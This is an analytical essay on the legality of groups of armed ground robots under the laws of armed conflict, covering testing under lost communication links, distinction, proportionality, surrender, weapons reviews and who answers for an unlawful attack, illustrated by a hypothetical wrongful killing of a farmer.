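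Letting a robot fire by itself solves the problem of short communication range only if the robot can also tell friend from foe. Anisimov listed difficulties with both among the problems of ground robots worldwide. Software has improved a great deal since 2018, but a lost link still removes the operator who might have caught a misidentified target.

Letting robots move but not fire on their own when the link fails still has drawbacks. Robots that hold their fire will sometimes leave soldiers without support, and an army may have to keep people in a position that an autonomous gun could have held. A robot that drives itself into a crowded street can also force the operator into a rushed decision when the link returns. Jamming is a strong reason to automate movement, but it doesn't make autonomous firing unavoidable. Commanders who reject autonomous firing have to plan for the lost support.

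### What a reviewer should see tested

The current directive requires realistic tests against enemies who take countermeasures, including analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior". Testing a robot group with a perfect radio link doesn't meet that requirement. Testers should cut the link before approval, between approval and firing, between two bursts and just after an order to stop. They should also slow the link down and block it in one direction at a time, because a robot that responds correctly to a lost link may still act on a message that is 30 seconds old.

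The tests should also split the group. The scout and the two guns can each be connected to the operator or cut off, which gives eight combinations, and a team could test all of them. With 20 robots there are more than a million, so testers would have to rely on simulations and a selection of the worst cases. The selection should include any small set of robots that has both a camera and a gun.

Testers should separately check what happens when the link returns. A relay may have stored an old approval that reaches the robots after the order to stop, and the robots should reject it. They should also keep accurate time even when the enemy is jamming satellite signals, because otherwise the expiry times on approvals won't work.

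The reviewer should ask for each robot's record of the orders it received, when it received them and what it did next, and should compare this record with what the operator's screen showed. The reviewer also needs to see which fallback the commander chose for the mission and whether the operator knew about it. An operator who wrongly believes a robot has stopped after losing its link may send a medic towards it while it is set to defend itself.

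## Judging the group against the laws of armed conflict

The laws of armed conflict bind states and people, and several of their duties fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They don't mention humans in, on or out of the loop. A soldier who approves a shot at a man with his hands up breaks the law even though a human is in the loop. A commander who sends robots out of radio range to destroy tanks in an empty desert may break no rule. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, objects to the loop terms partly because they don't specify how good the human involvement has to be. The control mode still matters to a judge, because it determines who could carry out each duty, and when.

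Most of the duties come from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. According to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified it by June 2025. Ukraine and Russia are parties. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Türkiye haven't signed. These six states are still bound by customary law, the practices that states follow because they believe the law requires them. The ICRC has collected customary law in a numbered list of rules. The United States disputes parts of the list, but states largely agree on the main rules on attacks.

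### Whether each attack needs its own human judgement

Some lawyers hold that a weapon with nobody in the loop can be lawful if its users can foresee and limit its effects. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2020), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control*, call this approach "boxed autonomy", in which a commander sets the kinds of target, the time and the area, and the machine chooses targets within those limits. No article of the Protocol requires the human judgement to come just before the shot. Artillery crews fire at places they can't see, and they can't recall a shell if a civilian walks into the target area after they fire. The roboticist Ronald Arkin adds the humanitarian argument that soldiers often break the law out of fear, anger or frustration, which robots don't feel.

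Other lawyers hold that a person must make the legal judgements for each attack, because those judgements depend on the facts at the time and place of the shot. A shell lands within about a minute, but a robot group may keep searching for hours after its commander has stopped looking. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that boxed autonomy seems to suit many targets that people have already found and mapped. But they object that a machine looking for unplanned targets will meet situations nobody could foresee when they switched it on, and that civilians may enter the box.

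The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) combines parts of both arguments. It accepts that people assess an autonomous weapon's attacks when they activate it, since they can't do so later. But it says they must then ensure that every possible strike would be lawful, whoever or whatever triggers it, throughout the area and period of operation.

The dispute is therefore about whether a judgement made at activation will still be correct when the group fires its last shot. Few lawyers should worry about a group operating for ten minutes in a fenced minefield, but nearly all should worry if it operates for a whole day in a town. For cases between these, they disagree about whether a person has to keep watching. The ICRC argues that instructions issued in advance can't be enough on their own, because the duty to call off an unlawful attack continues after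 launch. A military lawyer can answer that this duty covers only what is feasible.

*Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) reports that many disagreements about autonomous weapons are really older disagreements about the law, including one over what counts as a single attack.

### One attack or several

The legal duties apply to each attack. If an operator gives one approval and five robots fire ten grenades, a judge has to decide whether this was one attack or ten.

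The ICRC counts one attack each time an autonomous weapon selects and engages a particular person or object, even if it makes several strikes at once. Ten grenades fired together at one truck would be a single attack, but ten grenades fired at ten soldiers whom the software found one after another would be ten attacks. A single human approval would then have to be good enough for all ten.

Australia, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, the United States and several other states say that the military advantage should be judged from the attack as a whole. The ICRC replies that the whole must be a finite event with defined limits, and that strikes count as part of the same attack only if they are related, for example because they all serve to destroy one air defence system. By this test, robots' strikes on the guns of one trench in one afternoon could count as one attack, but a day of shooting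 at any soldier they find in a district probably couldn't.

Whether the grenades are judged together or separately can decide whether the attack was lawful. Suppose nine of ten grenades hit machine-gun crews with no civilians nearby, which lets a company take a village. The tenth hits a lone sentry in a house and will probably also kill a family of four. A commander might defend the four deaths as proportionate if they are weighed against taking the village. If the tenth grenade is judged alone, those deaths are weighed against removing one sentry and are almost certainly excessive. Even if a court judged the grenades together, the duty to keep civilian harm low would require the commander to leave out the tenth if the company could take the village without it.

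Judging each attack separately can also hide harm. If each of the ten grenades has a one-in-five chance of killing a civilian, each attack will probably kill no civilians. But the expected total is two deaths, and if the chances are independent, there is an 89 per cent chance of at least one. A careful judge will calculate the expected harm both for each attack and for all ten together.

How much time and ground one assessment can cover depends on how soon the facts behind it may change. Suppose the freight yard is empty at two o'clock, and civilians enter it at random about once every two hours. The yard has a 92 per cent chance of staying empty for ten minutes, but only a 37 per cent chance for two hours. A group can also spread over more ground than a single robot. If it covers four such yards, the chance that all four stay empty for ten minutes is 72 per cent. The assessment can last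 longer if somebody watches the gates and can stop the robots.

### Distinction

Article 48 of the Protocol and customary Rules 1 and 7 contain the rule of distinction. A robot can measure a person's shape, heat and movement, and its software may recognise a rifle or a uniform. But a person's legal status can depend on their motive. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A camera would record the same scene whatever the thief's motive, but a thief acting for personal gain keeps their legal protection from attack, while one helping the enemy loses it during the theft.

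Having several robots helps with only some of these problems. A second robot on the far side of the yard may see that what looked like a rifle is a length of pipe, but five robots are no better than one at working out why a civilian is carrying a real rifle.

Article 50 requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The ICRC also requires them to assess whether there are enough signs to justify an attack. Engineers may answer this legal question without noticing when they set a confidence threshold. If the group can fire at anyone the software rates as 80 per cent likely to be a fighter, and the ratings are accurate, the engineers have decided that a one-in-five chance of shooting a civilian doesn't count as doubt.

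Arkin's argument is stronger here than it first appears, because an army can let a robot wait until someone fires at it, while a soldier who waits to see whether someone is hostile may die. Opening fire is much better evidence of hostility than carrying a rifle. However, armies also want robots for assaults, in which the robots would fire first. In addition, a person who fired a minute ago may since have been wounded.

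Objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, are easier to classify than people, but objects that are military only through their use are not. The ICRC warns that a weapon designed to attack soldiers' converted trucks could easily attack civilians fleeing in similar ones. In its view, activating a weapon without knowing what else might trigger it would be an indiscriminate attack, which Article 51(4) and Rules 11 to 13 forbid.

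The ICRC also believes that complex swarms based on machine learning would probably be indiscriminate by nature, because commanders could predict their behaviour only in terms of probability. That seems too broad, since gunners can also predict only the probable landing point of a shell. But an artillery shell usually misses by a distance the gunners can estimate, while a swarm may mistakenly attack a different person. The commander therefore needs to know how often the swarm chooses the wrong target, as well as how accurately it shoots.

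### Proportionality

Under the rule of proportionality in Article 51(5)(b) and Rule 14, the people who plan or decide on the attack must weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage beforehand. They must include indirect harm they can reasonably foresee, for example if a grenade cuts the power to a clinic next to the yard.

Software can help estimate the harm by counting the people near a target and calculating how far fragments will fly. Somebody has to tell the software the military advantage, because that depends on the rest of the battle. A machine gun that covers a road is an important target while a company has to cross, but much less important an hour later.

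In a group, the information needed to weigh civilian harm against the target's value may be scattered. The robots have the pictures of the civilians, the commander knows why the target matters, and the operator may know little about either. If the operator approves each attack, the commander can help by stating beforehand how much civilian harm each kind of target would justify, which will often be none. A supervisor on the loop needs the same guidance but has only seconds to apply it.

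With no human in the loop, the commander has to weigh civilian harm against the value of targets that nobody has found yet. Every possible strike has to be lawful, so the commander must consider the worst combination, which is the greatest foreseeable civilian harm and the least valuable target. If there may be a family in the yard and the robots may fire at a lone sentry, the plan fails this test even if most strikes would be lawful. If no civilians can be there, the comparison is easy.

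### Precautions

Article 57 and Rules 15 to 21 require feasible precautions, meaning those that are practically possible in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. Infantry often can't take a longer look because of the danger to the soldiers. An army that sends a robot mainly risks equipment, so it can more often wait, move closer or get a view from a second robot. It can also use a loudspeaker to give residents the warning that Article 57(2)(c) requires when an attack may affect them and circumstances permit. A judge should therefore expect more checking from a robot group than from a patrol in the same street.

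Officers can object that soldiers behind the robots may be under fire, that surprise may be essential, and that an army with only four robots left can't treat them as expendable. The law allows for these concerns, but a judge should ask how they applied to the particular attack. The risk of losing a robot is a much weaker reason for haste than the risk of losing the patrol it covers.

Choosing how humans control the group can itself be a precaution. According to the ICRC, attackers can't skip a precaution because an autonomous weapon acts too fast for it, if another weapon would have made that precaution feasible. The law may therefore require human approval to fire when the group can operate with or without it, the communications link is working and the situation isn't urgent.

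*Guidelines & Key Issues* (2026), addressed to Ukraine's forces by the humanitarian organisation Geneva Call, turns these duties into practical instructions. Crews should, where feasible, confirm a target from at least two independent sources, and they must suspend the attack if they doubt the target's status. Two robots with the same software may not count as independent. Crews must also complete a checklist before launch, but a superior commander can authorise the launch without it.

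Under Article 57(2)(b) and Rule 19, attackers must call off an attack once it "becomes apparent" that the target is protected or that the civilian harm would be excessive. With a human in the loop, the operator can refuse approval, but must also be able to withdraw it before the gun fires. A supervisor on the loop may not have time to notice the problem and stop the robots before they fire. With nobody in the loop, only an expiry time or some other built-in limit can end the attack. The ICRC doesn't accept that such technical features alone fulfil the duty.

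It isn't obvious what "becomes apparent" means when nobody is watching. The ICRC says that attackers must do everything feasible to collect up-to-date information until the launch and, where feasible, during the attack. On this reading, if the scout's camera recorded a child and the army could have shown the picture to an operator, the army can't excuse the attack by saying that nobody looked. A lawyer could argue instead that the duty never arises because nothing has become apparent to any person, but that reading is worse because it would give armies a reason not to look.

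### Surrendering to a machine

Article 41 and Rule 47 forbid attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. This includes people in the enemy's power, people who clearly express an intention to surrender, and people who can't defend themselves because they are unconscious, wounded or sick. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape.

On land, soldiers usually surrender by laying down their weapons and raising their hands, but the law doesn't prescribe a method. States even disagree about the white flag, which Belgium and France treat as a sign of surrender and Canada and the United States treat as a request to negotiate. Either meaning is a good reason to hold fire. Software may also miss the context of a gesture. The ICRC points out that a soldier putting down a weapon and one preparing to shoot may look similar to a robot's sensors.

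The person surrendering must make the intention clear, according to *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (Articles of War, 2023), by William Biggerstaff and Caitlin Chiaramonte, two American officers who teach military law. Article 41 also protects anyone who "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as out of the fight. The test is what a competent observer would have recognised, so an army can't claim that a gesture was unclear just because its software couldn't recognise it, or reduce the protection by sending a less capable machine. The cardboard sign in the Kharkiv region would pass this test, even though software that looks only for raised hands would miss it.

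Lawyers also disagree about whether soldiers can surrender to a machine that can't physically take them prisoner. In Iraq, American helicopter pilots killed two insurgents who were trying to surrender, on legal advice that ground forces can't surrender to aircraft. Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte prefer to decide case by case. They examined a Ukrainian programme in which a Russian soldier arranges to meet an aerial drone and raises his hands. The drone moves up and down to acknowledge him, and he follows it to Ukrainian troops. They conclude that he has surrendered once he follows the operator's directions, even if the drone is unarmed, because the operator controls him much as a lone infantry soldier would.

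This reasoning should also apply to a ground robot with an operator, since the robot can stay next to the prisoner. It doesn't work if nobody is watching, because then nobody can acknowledge the surrender or give directions. A strict lawyer might conclude that the surrender has no effect and that the soldier remains a lawful target. The army would then escape its duty to take prisoners by keeping its people away. That would be hard to reconcile with the American law-of-war manual, which, as quoted by Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte, bars an army from refusing a surrender because guarding prisoners would be inconvenient or impractical.

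Article 40 also prohibits ordering that there be no survivors, and fighting on that basis. The ICRC believes an army could violate the ban on fighting this way by using autonomous weapons that attack people without recognising that they have surrendered or are helpless. It considers this particularly likely with swarms, because they may keep striking soldiers who are already out of the fight.

There is no good public evidence that a robot can recognise surrender by itself. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian soldiers* describes a video in which three soldiers take off their gear and lie down next to an armed robot. The article calls the robot autonomous, but the video comes from the robot's manufacturer, DevDroid. RTÉ describes a related model as remotely operated, so an operator was probably watching.

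### Telling the other robots

Once somebody recognises that a soldier is surrendering, everyone else who might attack him needs to know. If Gun A's operator sees a man raise his hands, the man may still look like an enemy soldier on Gun B's screen and to the pilots of nearby aerial drones. The operator should mark him as protected on the shared map, and the mark has to move with him. The unit also has to warn any infantry and artillery along his route. Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte raise this problem for prisoners who follow drones.

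If the robots lose sight of the man, they should hold fire on anyone within the distance he could have walked. At an ordinary pace, this is about 160 metres after two minutes. An army won't want such a large no-fire zone during a battle, so it has a strong reason to keep a camera on him. Only a person should be able to remove the mark, because software might classify a stumble or a hand reaching for identity papers as a hostile act.

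Enemy soldiers may pretend to surrender so they can get close to a robot. If none of the army's own people are nearby, this endangers only equipment, so the risk is a much weaker reason to keep firing than it would be for infantry. Geneva Call recommends that crews use the machines to give instructions for a safe surrender where feasible. For example, an operator could tell the soldiers to stop at a distance.

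### The wounded and the prisoners

A wounded soldier can change from a lawful target to a protected person within seconds, and may lie still, crawl or wave incoherently in pain. An operator in the loop can look again before each burst, but a supervisor on the loop may not have time to. If humans are out of the loop, the soldier's protection depends on whether the software can recognise that someone is helpless.

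An army's legal duties continue after the shooting stops. The First Geneva Convention requires armies to search for and collect the wounded, including the enemy's, and the Third requires them to protect, feed and treat prisoners. Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte ask whether an army would have to drop supplies to prisoners who can't reach its lines, or send medics to them. Ground robots can help by bringing water and carrying a stretcher, but they can't search a prisoner for weapons or stop heavy bleeding.

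Article 41(3) requires an army to release its prisoners and take all feasible precautions for their safety if unusual conditions of combat prevent it from evacuating them. An army that attacks with robots alone therefore needs a plan for the people it may wound or capture. For example, it could keep medics ready behind the robots and prepare a safe route to its lines. If the group operates with humans out of the loop, it may also take a prisoner without anyone in the army knowing.

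### Reviewing the group as a weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. It is disputed whether customary law requires the same of states that are not party to the Protocol, but the United States, which is not a party, reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

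A state could approve every robot separately and still field an unlawful group. Suppose each robot wrongly labels one surrendering soldier in 20 as a threat, and five robots look at the same man. If one "threat" label is enough for the group to fire, and the robots' errors are independent, the group will attack him about 23 per cent of the time. If all five robots must agree, the group will almost never attack him. If the robots always make the same errors, the figure is 5 per cent under either rule. Tests of a single robot can't show which of these figures is right. Oktenli argues in his article for the Lieber Institute that choosing a group decision rule is as much a legal decision as an engineering one, and that the Article 36 review should cover it.

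According to the ICRC, states must conduct a new review when a modification changes a weapon's function or effects. This requirement could apply to a robot group.

| Change | Is a new review needed? |
|---|---|
| An update to route planning | Probably not, if repeated tests show that it doesn't affect which targets the group attacks or from where |
| An update to target recognition | Yes |
| Another robot of the same type | Not within the group size that the first review covered, but yes above it |
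| A robot with a new sensor or weapon | Yes |
| A different group decision rule | Yes |
| Software that continues to learn during use | Yes, whenever the learning affects how the group selects or attacks targets |
| A move from open country to a town | Yes, unless the first review covered towns |

Adding robots to a group can change its error rate even when the software stays the same. In the example of the surrendering soldier, if one robot's label is enough for the group to fire and the robots' errors are independent, increasing the group from five robots to eight raises the chance of an attack on him from 23 to 34 per cent.

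Armies at war may object that they update software every week, and that a slow review could leave soldiers with an older version that makes more mistakes. One solution is to repeat a fixed set of tests after every update. Lawyers could decide beforehand how large a change in the results would require a full review. The tests should include surrender, wounded people and civilians close to a target, because an update that improves the detection of soldiers may make the robots handle these cases worse.

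Reviewers could take test cases from the compendium by Persi Paoli and colleagues, which includes an assault on a fortified line and a road where it is hard to tell who is a civilian. Users start from a basic situation, choose a way to use the weapon, and change conditions such as the number of civilians. UNIDIR's *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* (2026) explains that the 43 scenarios come with legal questions but no answers, so two states could use the same scenario and reach different conclusions.

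A favourable review covers only the normal or expected use of the group. The commander still has to judge each attack.

### The duties in each control mode

In this table, "plausible" means a careful army could probably comply, "doubtful" means the known facts suggest it often couldn't, and "disputed" means lawyers disagree about what the duty requires.

| Duty | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
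|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Plausible, if the operator has a clear picture and enough time | Plausible against tanks and incoming weapons, doubtful against people in a town | Plausible against tanks in an empty area, disputed against people |
| Proportionality | Plausible, if the operator knows how much the target matters | Doubtful with civilians nearby, because there is little time to weigh the harm | Plausible if no civilians can be present, otherwise disputed |
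| Verifying the target and choosing the safest feasible method | Plausible | Doubtful if a working link would have allowed human approval | Disputed, particularly if a more controllable weapon was available |
| Cancelling or suspending an attack | Plausible, if the operator can withdraw an approval | Doubtful if the robots fire faster than the supervisor can react | Disputed whether expiry times and built-in limits are enough |
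| Sparing people who surrender or are wounded | Plausible, if the operator looks again before each burst and the other robots receive the news | Doubtful | Doubtful, because no public evidence shows that software can recognise them |
| Caring for prisoners and the wounded | Plausible, if the army has planned for it | Plausible, on the same condition | Doubtful, because nobody may know that they are there |
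| Reviewing the group as a weapon | Plausible, if the tests cover the whole group | Plausible, if the tests also measure the supervisor's reaction time | Disputed for groups whose behaviour is hard to predict |

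## Who answers for an unlawful attack

Once lawyers agree that an attack was unlawful, they still have to establish who is responsible for it. Suppose a farmer is walking home at dusk carrying a long-handled hoe. A scout robot labels him "armed person" and sends his position to a gun robot, which shoots him. Many people helped to cause his death, including the engineers who trained the recognition software, the commander who sent the robots and perhaps an operator at a screen. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) points out that legal responsibility is a judgement about who ought to bear the consequences, not a factual finding about who caused the death.

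The law has several ways of assigning responsibility for an unlawful attack, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same death. A state may be responsible even if no individual is guilty, and an army may punish a soldier whom no war crimes court could convict.

### The test for each kind of responsibility

In principle, the state is the easiest party to hold responsible. Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Lawyers widely regard these rules as customary law, though they aren't a treaty. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for SIPRI, explain that soldiers act for their state and that a failure to act can also be a breach. The rules don't require intent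 or damage, though the obligation breached may.

Lawyers disagree about whether a state breaks the law when its weapon hits a civilian by accident, so it is only partly true that states answer regardless of intent. According to Bo and colleagues, the United States holds that unintended harm from an equipment malfunction isn't in itself a violation, while Switzerland holds that states remain responsible for unlawful acts even when a malfunction caused them. The answer depends largely on how much care the attackers took. One proposed standard is what a reasonable commander would have done with the information reasonably available at the time. If the army could easily have shown the operator a second view of the farmer and didn't, the state has probably breached its duty to verify the target, even if nobody intended to hit a civilian.

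A state can also breach its duties long before an attack, for example by skipping the weapons review or failing to train its soldiers in the law. But another state is unlikely to bring a claim over a missing review unless it led to an attack that injured that state or its people. States also don't have to publish their reviews, so outsiders may never learn that one was missing.

Individual criminal guilt is much harder to prove. A prosecutor has to show that a human being committed or took part in a serious violation, such as an attack on a civilian, with a guilty state of mind. Two treaties define that state of mind differently. Additional Protocol I requires the person to have acted "wilfully". The Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), requires intent and knowledge. Applied to someone who approves the attack on the farmer, the possible states of mind are:

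- Direct intent: the person knows that he is a farmer and means to kill him. This is a war crime under both treaties.
- Indirect intent: the person doesn't want to harm civilians but is practically certain that the attack will. This is also a war crime under both.
- Recklessness: the person realises that he may be a farmer and takes an unjustifiable risk. The ICRC and international tribunals have read "wilfully" as including this, but many scholars conclude that the Rome Statute generally excludes it. Some argue that the statute covers a related state of mind, *dolus eventualis*, in which a person foresees the harm and accepts it.
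- Negligence: the person never considers that he may be a farmer, but should have. This isn't a war crime under either treaty, although some countries punish it under their own laws.

An operator who honestly mistakes a farmer for a fighter has not intended to attack a civilian. Failing to take precautions isn't a war crime in itself, but a court may treat it as evidence of the attacker's intent. Most wrongful attacks by robot groups will probably result from carelessness or error, so they will tend to be cases where the treaties disagree or impose no criminal punishment.

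Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can also be guilty because of crimes that subordinates committed. The Rome Statute sets three main conditions:

- The people who committed the crime were under the commander's effective command and control, and the commander failed to control them properly.
- The commander knew about the crime or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known".
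- The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crime, or to report it to the authorities.

The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked instead whether the commander "had reason to know", which required information that put the commander on notice. Miller (2021), a US Army lawyer, writes in *Command Responsibility* that commanders must seek out information reasonably available to them and can't rely on assurances they should have known were unreliable. Miller adds that the doctrine applies at every level of command, including the civilian leadership.

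"Should have known" is much easier for a prosecutor to prove than intent, but it applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. If the operator made an honest mistake, there was no crime for the commander to prevent. Some lawyers compare the robot itself to a subordinate, which would solve this problem, but a robot can't have a guilty mind and the ICC tries only human beings. States taking part in the UN weapons talks also agreed in 2019 that accountability can't pass to machines.

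Military discipline can deal with ordinary carelessness. American military law defines simple negligence as failing to take the care that a reasonably careful person would have taken in similar circumstances. Ignoring the weapon's manual or skipping a required check could meet that definition. An army can therefore punish the operator without proving a war crime, but it decides whether to investigate its own soldiers.

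The farmer's family may still receive nothing. A state that breaks international law owes reparation, but Crootof (2022) observes in *War Torts* that international law gives injured civilians no individual remedy. Nobody is liable for harm that was lawful but unintended. Armies sometimes make *ex gratia* payments, which are voluntary and don't admit liability.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a more basic difficulty in a 2004 paper, *The Responsibility Gap*. Manufacturers and operators normally bear responsibility for their machines because they can predict and control what the machines do. A machine that keeps learning can change the rules by which it acts, so nobody can predict its behaviour. Matthias concluded that blaming the manufacturer or operator for that behaviour would be unfair, and that society must either give up such machines or accept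 that the traditional ways of assigning responsibility don't cover them.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He thought it would be unfair to blame programmers if they had warned the army that the machine might attack the wrong targets, or if it made choices they couldn't predict. He also thought it would be unfair to blame the commander for targets the machine chose by itself. He didn't think the machine could be held responsible either, because nobody can meaningfully punish something that can't suffer. He argued that a war is just only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths in it, so using these weapons would be unethical.

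The argument is most persuasive for a machine that learns during the mission. Many systems learn only during training, and their software stays fixed until the next update. Bo and colleagues report that some states have promised never to deploy weapons that keep learning in use. But several robots with fixed software can still interact in ways nobody has tested, so banning learning in the field would not remove the problem for groups.

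When it released its legal report *Mind the Gap* in 2015, Human Rights Watch warned that programmers, manufacturers and military personnel could all escape liability for unlawful deaths. A commander who deliberately used a robot to kill civilians could be held criminally liable, but usually not one whose robot killed them unexpectedly. Families who sued would often find that armed forces and their contractors had legal immunity, especially in the United States.

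There are three main replies, and each deals with a different part of the problem.

Many military lawyers say commanders are responsible for the decision to deploy the weapon. Miller proposes that commanders must be able to understand what the weapon can do, limit at least the time and space in which it operates, and investigate when it does something unexpected. A commander who sends a robot group into a valley without reading its test results can't then claim to be surprised by what it does. The duty to investigate also makes a repeated accident harder to excuse, because once a scout robot has mistaken a hoe for a rifle, a second mistake of the same kind is foreseeable.

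This reply shows how a careless commander can be held responsible, at least through military discipline and sometimes under criminal law. It doesn't cover a careful commander whose well-tested robots fail in a way nobody could have foreseen. Defenders can say that this is no injustice, since soldiers sometimes kill civilians with a faulty shell and no one is to blame. Sparrow's supporters can answer that a faulty shell is an exception, whereas an army that fields software with a known error rate expects some of these deaths. I would treat the two cases alike only if the commander had no useful way to estimate that rate.

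The second reply is that the state answers for the attack even if no individual is guilty, so the farmer's family and his government can hold it responsible when many people share the fault. This doesn't settle the dispute about accidents, and it punishes nobody. The family also usually depends on a government to press the claim, which is little help if the robots belonged to their own army.

In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) accepts that there is a gap in criminal liability. She expects autonomous weapons to commit serious violations, such as sinking a cruise ship or destroying a village, without any human acting intentionally or recklessly, and argues that nobody can or should be criminally liable for these. She proposes borrowing from tort law, the part of civil law under which people pay for harm they have caused even if they committed no crime. States would pay for the injuries without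 proof that anyone acted intentionally or recklessly. Her 2022 article extends the idea to civilian harm in war more generally, including harm from lawful attacks.

Crootof's proposal would close the gap in compensation and give states a financial reason to field safer weapons. It would not satisfy people who think a wrongful killing calls for condemnation as well as money, and a rich state might simply budget for the payments. The farmer's family also can't rely on it today, because it is only a proposal.

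In a later essay, Marta Bo disputes that gaps in accountability for mistakes in war are inevitable, whether or not AI caused the mistakes. States could narrow the accountability gap by agreeing that recklessness is enough for a war crime. That standard would cover people who knowingly took a serious risk without justification, but it would still not cover a careful commander.

### What a group adds

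One of the main concerns Bo and colleagues raise about autonomous weapons in general is especially serious for groups. Designers, programmers, people who label training images, commanders and operators all help to determine what the weapon attacks, and each has to assume that the others did their work properly. The engineers may have tested the scout only on open ground and expected the army to use it there, while the commander assumed that the tests covered farmland. Both assumptions may have been reasonable, but the farmer died because they didn't match.

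Some lawyers say that one person, normally the commander, must make all the legal judgements about an attack and answer for them. Others say that the whole chain of command shares this work. Under the first view, investigators know who is responsible, but the job may be too much for any one officer. The second view describes the work more accurately, but it lets everyone in the chain blame someone else. Under either view, the state must organise the chain so that someone is responsible for checking whether its parts work together.

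A group can also go wrong when every robot works as designed. Suppose the group's rule requires two reports before a gun may fire. The scout labels the farmer a target and sends the label to both guns. Gun A forwards it to Gun B, which counts the scout's message and the forwarded copy as two reports and shoots. The scout's log shows one doubtful label, Gun A's shows a correctly forwarded message, and Gun B's shows that the condition for firing was met. Investigators will find the fault only if they compare the logs and notice that both reports came from the same picture. Responsibility then probably lies with whoever wrote or approved the counting rule, and that person's name may not appear in any of the three logs.

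Burak Oktenli argues in an article for the Lieber Institute that the record made after an attack in a large drone operation has to capture what the drones did as a group, because it won't contain a neat sequence of individual human decisions.

Responsibility is even harder to assign when the scout and the gun belong to different units, or to different countries in a coalition. The soldier supervising the scout may not know that anyone is about to shoot, and the soldier supervising the gun may never have seen the farmer. A state that knowingly helps another to break international law is responsible for that help, though lawyers dispute whether it must also have intended the violation. Sending a label that was wrong by honest mistake would hardly count as knowing help. It might count if the scout's army kept sending labels after being told that its partner fired on them without checking.

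### The farmer's death, judged three times

In his July 2026 article, Oktenli names no prosecution or inquiry that has tested these rules on a robot group. There may be cases he doesn't mention, but an invented case lets us change one fact at a time. In all three versions below, the farmer is a civilian taking no part in the fighting, and another camera in the group could have shown that he was carrying a hoe.

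#### The operator approves

The operator sees the label "armed person" above a cropped picture that is nine seconds old. She could open a second camera view, but she approves the shot without doing so.

Her guilt depends on what she believed. If she trusted the label, she was negligent at most and committed no war crime under either treaty, though the army could discipline her if its rules required the second view. If she thought the rifle might well be a hoe and approved the attack anyway, she was reckless, and a court applying the Protocol's standard could convict her, though the ICC probably couldn't.

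The commander's criminal liability depends partly on the operator's. If she was criminally reckless, the commander may be guilty too, for example after ignoring results from exercises in which she repeatedly approved attacks on people carrying brooms. If she made an honest mistake, command responsibility doesn't apply, but the army could still discipline the commander for leaving her in charge of too many robots.

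The developer is unlikely to be guilty of a war crime. A person is guilty of assisting one only if they made a substantial contribution and knew that their work would assist the crime, and the Rome Statute also requires that they acted for the purpose of facilitating it. An engineer who wrote poor recognition software has no such purpose. If the engineer finished the work in peacetime, a prosecutor may also struggle to connect it to the armed conflict.

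The state is probably responsible, because the operator's conduct counts as the state's and she had a feasible way to check the target but didn't use it.

#### The operator fails to stop the shot

Now the gun fires ten seconds after the alert unless the operator stops it. That gives her just enough time to stop one shot. If another robot raises an alert at the same moment and she deals with that one first, her order to stop the shot at the farmer arrives too late.

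If the operator had no time to stop the attack, she has done nothing wrong. If she had time, recognised the target as a farmer and chose to let the countdown run, her guilt depends on whether failing to stop an attack is the same as committing it, which has long been disputed. Additional Protocol I requires states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act when there was a duty to act. The delegates who drafted the Rome Statute couldn't agree on a general rule about omissions and left it out, and national laws differ.

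The commander chose the countdown and the number of robots. If trials had shown that the operator couldn't handle two alerts at once, the commander knew that her supervision would sometimes fail. But the operator committed no crime, so a prosecutor would have to charge the commander directly for launching the attack, and would have to prove at least recklessness, not just that the commander should have known of the risk.

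The developer might have designed a screen that put the farmer's alert behind a less urgent one. That could be a serious design fault and the basis of a claim under national law, but it is far from knowingly assisting a war crime.

The state can't defend itself by showing that the operator was too slow to cancel the attack. It chose an arrangement that gave her no realistic chance to do so, and it will have to explain why requiring her approval wasn't feasible.

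#### The operator is absent by design

In the last version, the commander authorises attacks on all armed persons in the valley until six o'clock, and nobody watches.

The robots have no operator who could answer for the shot. A technician who switched them on would be guilty only if the technician took part in a crime with the required knowledge.

The commander's guilt may depend on how many civilians are in the area. Suppose trials have shown that the scout wrongly labels one farmer in 20 as armed, and that its errors are independent. The chance of at least one wrongful attack is 5 per cent with one farmer in the valley, 87 per cent with 40, and more than 99 per cent with 100. A commander who knows these figures is taking a risk when there is one farmer, but is practically certain to cause an attack on a civilian when there are 100, which could amount to indirect intent. The defence might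 answer that the commander directed the attack at fighters. Neither treaty clearly defines a separate war crime of attacking without distinguishing between fighters and civilians, so the outcome would be uncertain.

A commander who never asked for the robots' trial results is harder to convict, because the prosecutor can't prove the commander knew what they showed. The "should have known" test is meant to stop commanders from benefiting from ignorance, but it applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime, and here the only "subordinate" is a machine. This is probably the most troubling part of the gap in criminal law. Military discipline can fill part of that gap if the army makes reading the results a duty.

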